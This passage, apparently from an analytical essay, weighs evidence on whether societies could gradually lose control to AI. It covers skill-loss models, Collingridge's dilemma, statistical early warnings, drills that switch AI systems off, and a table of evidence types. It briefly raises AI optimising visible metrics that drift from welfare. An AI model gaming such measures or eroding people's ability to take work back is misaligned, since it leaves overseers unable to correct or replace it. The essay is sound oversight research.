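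*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model with such a threshold, in which people lose skills when AI does their work and relearn them at a rate that depends on how much skill they have left. As an invented example, suppose a workforce's skill, c, ranges from 0 to 1 and grows without AI at a rate of 0.5 × c × (1 − c) a year. A workforce with half its skill left needs less than three years to get back to 80%. One with 1% left needs 12 years, and one with none left never recovers.

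Irreversibility in the paper follows from its assumption that people learn in proportion to what they already know, though the paper describes it as a result of the mathematics. In practice, people can also learn from manuals, retired colleagues or a country that kept the skill. Arkansas trained new assessors when it lost its care algorithm. An agency that loses a skill will rarely lose it for good, though the loss might be permanent if it happened everywhere at once.

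People might also be able to take work back from AI but never choose to. In the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), an organization that only minimizes costs never returns a job to a person once AI does it more cheaply, after allowing for risk, even though the model assumes that switching costs nothing. The paper calls this irreversibility "not absolute", because new regulation, riskier AI or better-trained people could change the decision. A test of whether staff can take the work back therefore doesn't show whether their employer would let them.

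### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why societies struggle to steer new technologies. Early on, they can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

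Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now that anyone can measure the pollution, cars are difficult to change because so much else depends on them.

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to predict the effects of a new technology, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it before it does much damage. England's exam-grading model came fairly close to this standard, but Robodebt fell far short.

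Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can know how much to spend on it without predictions. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor. He thinks prediction is a matter of degree, since the effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908. He would therefore require only some of the options under development to be easy to correct.

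AI is somewhere between these two cases. Proponents of the gradual scenarios have described the harm in some detail in advance, but they disagree about when it would happen and how likely it is. The effort needed to stay able to reverse course is easier to estimate. *The enrichment paradox* proposes that people do 20% of tasks without AI, equivalent to one day a week. In one run of its model, with highly capable AI, this rule preserved 92% more human capability than having no rule.

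The paper describes this as a very good tradeoff, but competition could make the rule hard to maintain. Suppose a task costs $1 by hand and 10 cents with AI. For 100 tasks, a fully automated company would pay $10, while a company that followed the rule would pay $28. The rule would probably last only if it also bound the company's rivals, so it has the same difficulty as other collective restrictions.

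### Evidence from institutions that still need people

Nearly all the encouraging cases so far, from Allegheny County's hotline to the dockworkers' contract, come from institutions that needed human labour. In the scenarios, control fails only once institutions no longer need people, so most of these successes are about equally likely whether or not the scenarios are correct (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Collecting more of them would barely change the estimate of how likely the scenarios are.

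Comparing cases by how much an institution needed the people who opposed it would be more useful. The Australian government had little need for the labour of the welfare recipients it pursued under Robodebt, but it still had to give way. That is some evidence against David Duvenaud's view that states treat people well because they need them. But the recipients had help from lawyers, journalists and other voters, many of whom the state did need.

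Retired people, a larger group in a similar position, do little paid work yet have considerable political influence in many democracies. This suggests that people can keep power after employers stop needing them. But pensioners live among working relatives and future pensioners who have reasons to protect them, and they would lose those allies if nobody's work were needed. Their influence is therefore weak evidence about a fully automated economy, though it is better evidence than the withdrawal of another algorithm.

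### Whether people would notice in time

Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline may undermine the means of correcting it and cause harms that people can't recognize in advance. People would get more of their news and analysis from AI, and officials might need AI to review decisions made by other AI systems. Later evidence would then be less reliable.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* criticizes a model by Sahoo in which society begins with healthy habits of thought and loses them as it delegates to AI. The post suggests that people's ability to establish facts may already have declined enough to influence what they delegate, in which case even today's evidence is partly compromised.

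The argument is plausible, but it could also be used to explain away any reassuring result, so it needs a testable prediction. One possible prediction is that, as institutions adopt AI, officials will take longer and longer to act on warnings that an insider or auditor has already documented. If response times got shorter instead, that would count against the argument.

Duvenaud wants better forecasting and institutions in place before people lose practical power. In the 2025 interview, he told Wiblin about plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He also described a project to train a language model only on text written before about 1930 and have it predict the headlines of 1940. If the forecasting method worked well on the past, researchers could use it with a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. Recording forecasts in advance would make it easier to notice when events differed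 from what was expected. But the researchers would have tested their method on a century in which states needed their citizens, so it might fail when that changed.

Critics can reply that people won't all face the problem at once. If AI spreads unevenly, as Jedlička expects, the first industries and countries to automate could serve as tests for the rest, though he doesn't draw this conclusion. If a country automated nearly all its work and its citizens could still change course, that would be much better evidence against gradual loss of control than anything available today, and if they couldn't, other countries would have a warning.

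The warning would be useful only if the countries that automated first were far enough ahead of the others. The Dutch court's ruling against SyRI came six years after the system got its legal basis. If a warning took that long, a country two years behind the leading one would already have automated too. Other countries would also have to check whether the leading country's citizens were losing influence, because during the long comfortable period that Duvenaud thinks possible, that country might otherwise look like a success worth copying.

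Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the damage would stay where it began, even if some parts of society drift faster than others. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. A heavily automated industry could likewise lobby against restrictions elsewhere before anyone had learned from its example.

A single industry is also a limited test because the country around it still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It can show whether skills survive automation and whether reversing it is affordable, but not whether a state would listen to people it no longer needed. Testing that would require a whole country to automate, and even then its allies and trading partners might still depend on human labour and put pressure on its government.

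### Statistical early warnings

If control does have a sharp threshold, statistical signs might show that it is close. Ecologists and climate scientists look for critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) compares a stable system to a ball resting in a well. As the well gets shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after a push. Consecutive measurements of the system then become more alike, while the overall spread of measurements widens.

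Suppose a share a of any disturbance remains after one period, and new random shocks have a variance of 1. The variance of the measurements is then

variance = 1 ÷ (1 − a²)

At a = 0.5, the variance is 1.3, and a disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size in about three periods. At a = 0.9, the variance is 5.3, and the same recovery takes about 22 periods.

In principle, researchers could look for this pattern in how quickly wellbeing recovers after recessions. But with 16 annual surveys and a true value of 0.5, the estimate of *a* would have a margin of error of about ±0.4, so researchers could barely distinguish it from 0.9. More frequent data would help. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, measurements must be frequent enough to follow each recovery, and large measurement errors can hide the signal.

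These indicators also miss real transitions and raise false alarms. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that some systems change abruptly without slowing down first, while others slow down but never change abruptly. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never tip, in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the signs may appear only very close to the tipping point in systems with several interacting variables.

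Results from the field are mixed. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, a review, reports that the first validation on real epidemiological data supported the method's potential. But *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) and *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), on honey bee colony collapse, were less encouraging. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning signs in either bird species, a result that was hard to interpret because nobody knew whether the populations were about to crash. Anyone who applied the method to human control of AI would have the same problem.

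*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) measured the trade-off between misses and false alarms. In simulations, indicators set to catch 90% of real transitions also gave false alarms in about half the cases where no transition was coming. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that a society was approaching a threshold, an alarm with those error rates would raise that estimate to only 31%, and no alarm would lower it to 5%.

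The absence of an alarm could be quite reassuring, but only if the transition is one that produces warning signs. If only half of the possible transitions did, the estimate would fall to 13% instead of 5%. If reversal becomes steadily harder without crossing a threshold, there may be no slowing down to detect.

### Switching systems off on purpose

Researchers can test how stable an institution is without waiting for a shock, by creating a small disturbance and timing the recovery. In one such reversal drill, an organization could turn off an AI system for a week each year and have ordinary staff do its work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures make an interruption less damaging, and a drill shows whether an organization has them.

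For the drill, an agency could switch the system off in randomly chosen offices and compare them with offices where it stayed on. The agency would have to decide in advance what counts as failure, such as a backlog that takes more than a month to clear. The staff should include people hired after the system arrived, and they shouldn't be able to use another AI system instead. The drill should also be long enough that staff can't get through it by postponing work, as they could in a one-day drill.

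Thirty drills without a failure would still allow a failure rate of about 10% at 95% confidence, because if the true rate were 9.5%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.905³⁰, or 5%. At that rate, in a country with 1,000 agencies that rely on AI, about 100 might be unable to take their work back. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% at the same confidence would take 299 drills without a failure.

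Even this calculation assumes that the drills are independent and the failure rate is constant. Thirty drills at one office might all succeed because of the same two experienced employees, and the results would be out of date once they retired. An agency that drills alone can also borrow staff from its neighbours. In a real emergency, many agencies might need those people at once, so some drills should cover several agencies together.

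Unplanned outages are natural experiments in working without AI, and nobody can prepare for them. Italy's ban on ChatGPT worked much like one, although some developers probably found ways around it. OpenAI's September 2026 pause could be another if the company published how its staff managed.

Short outages mostly show how disruptive an interruption is. People may wait for the system to come back, so a large fall in output doesn't prove that they couldn't do the work by hand. Researchers should therefore record how much of the work people took over and how many mistakes they made. If a similar outage several years later caused more disruption and people took over less of the work, that would be a sign of growing dependence.

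Agencies can also test manual skills without switching anything off. Each year, a random sample of staff could work without AI on old cases whose outcomes are known. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% would take about 250 test cases before the fall and 250 after it. Comparing people hired before and after the system arrived would show whether the skill was passing to new staff or would disappear when the earlier hires left.

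These tests could also check a prediction of *The enrichment paradox*, that people recover skills more slowly after AI is removed than they lost them. If groups that had relied on AI for longer recovered just as fast as the others, the threshold in the paper's model would look much less plausible. If recovery took longer with each extra year of reliance, agencies would have a reason to require regular manual work while experienced staff were still there to teach it.

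### The five kinds of evidence compared

The ratings below are judgements about how well each kind of evidence distinguishes gradual loss of control from a future in which people stay in charge.

| Evidence | When it could appear | How well it separates the hypotheses | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human vetoes | Now for a single test; several years for a trend | Weak so far; moderate if catch rates hold as AI does more of the work | Planted-error tests of reviewers who have never done the job without AI |
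| Withdrawn systems and paused training | Now for systems that are easy to replace; about ten years for deep dependence | Weak so far; strong for systems that work well and that people rely on heavily | Repeated drills, including joint ones, and pauses that outsiders verify |
| Collective restrictions | From 2030, when the writers' and dockworkers' contracts expire | Moderate at best so far; strong if the limits outlast the need for the workers | Renewal without a large payment after AI can do the work for less |
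| Metrics that keep tracking welfare | About a year for a product experiment; longer for an institution | Moderate for Christiano's first mechanism; weak for loss of influence | A secret held-out measure, tested again after a more capable AI takes over |
| Wellbeing and trust surveys | 2034 to 2038 for a slow decline that began in 2023 | Weak, because people can prosper while losing control | Questions about political influence, and comparisons between places that adopt AI at different times |
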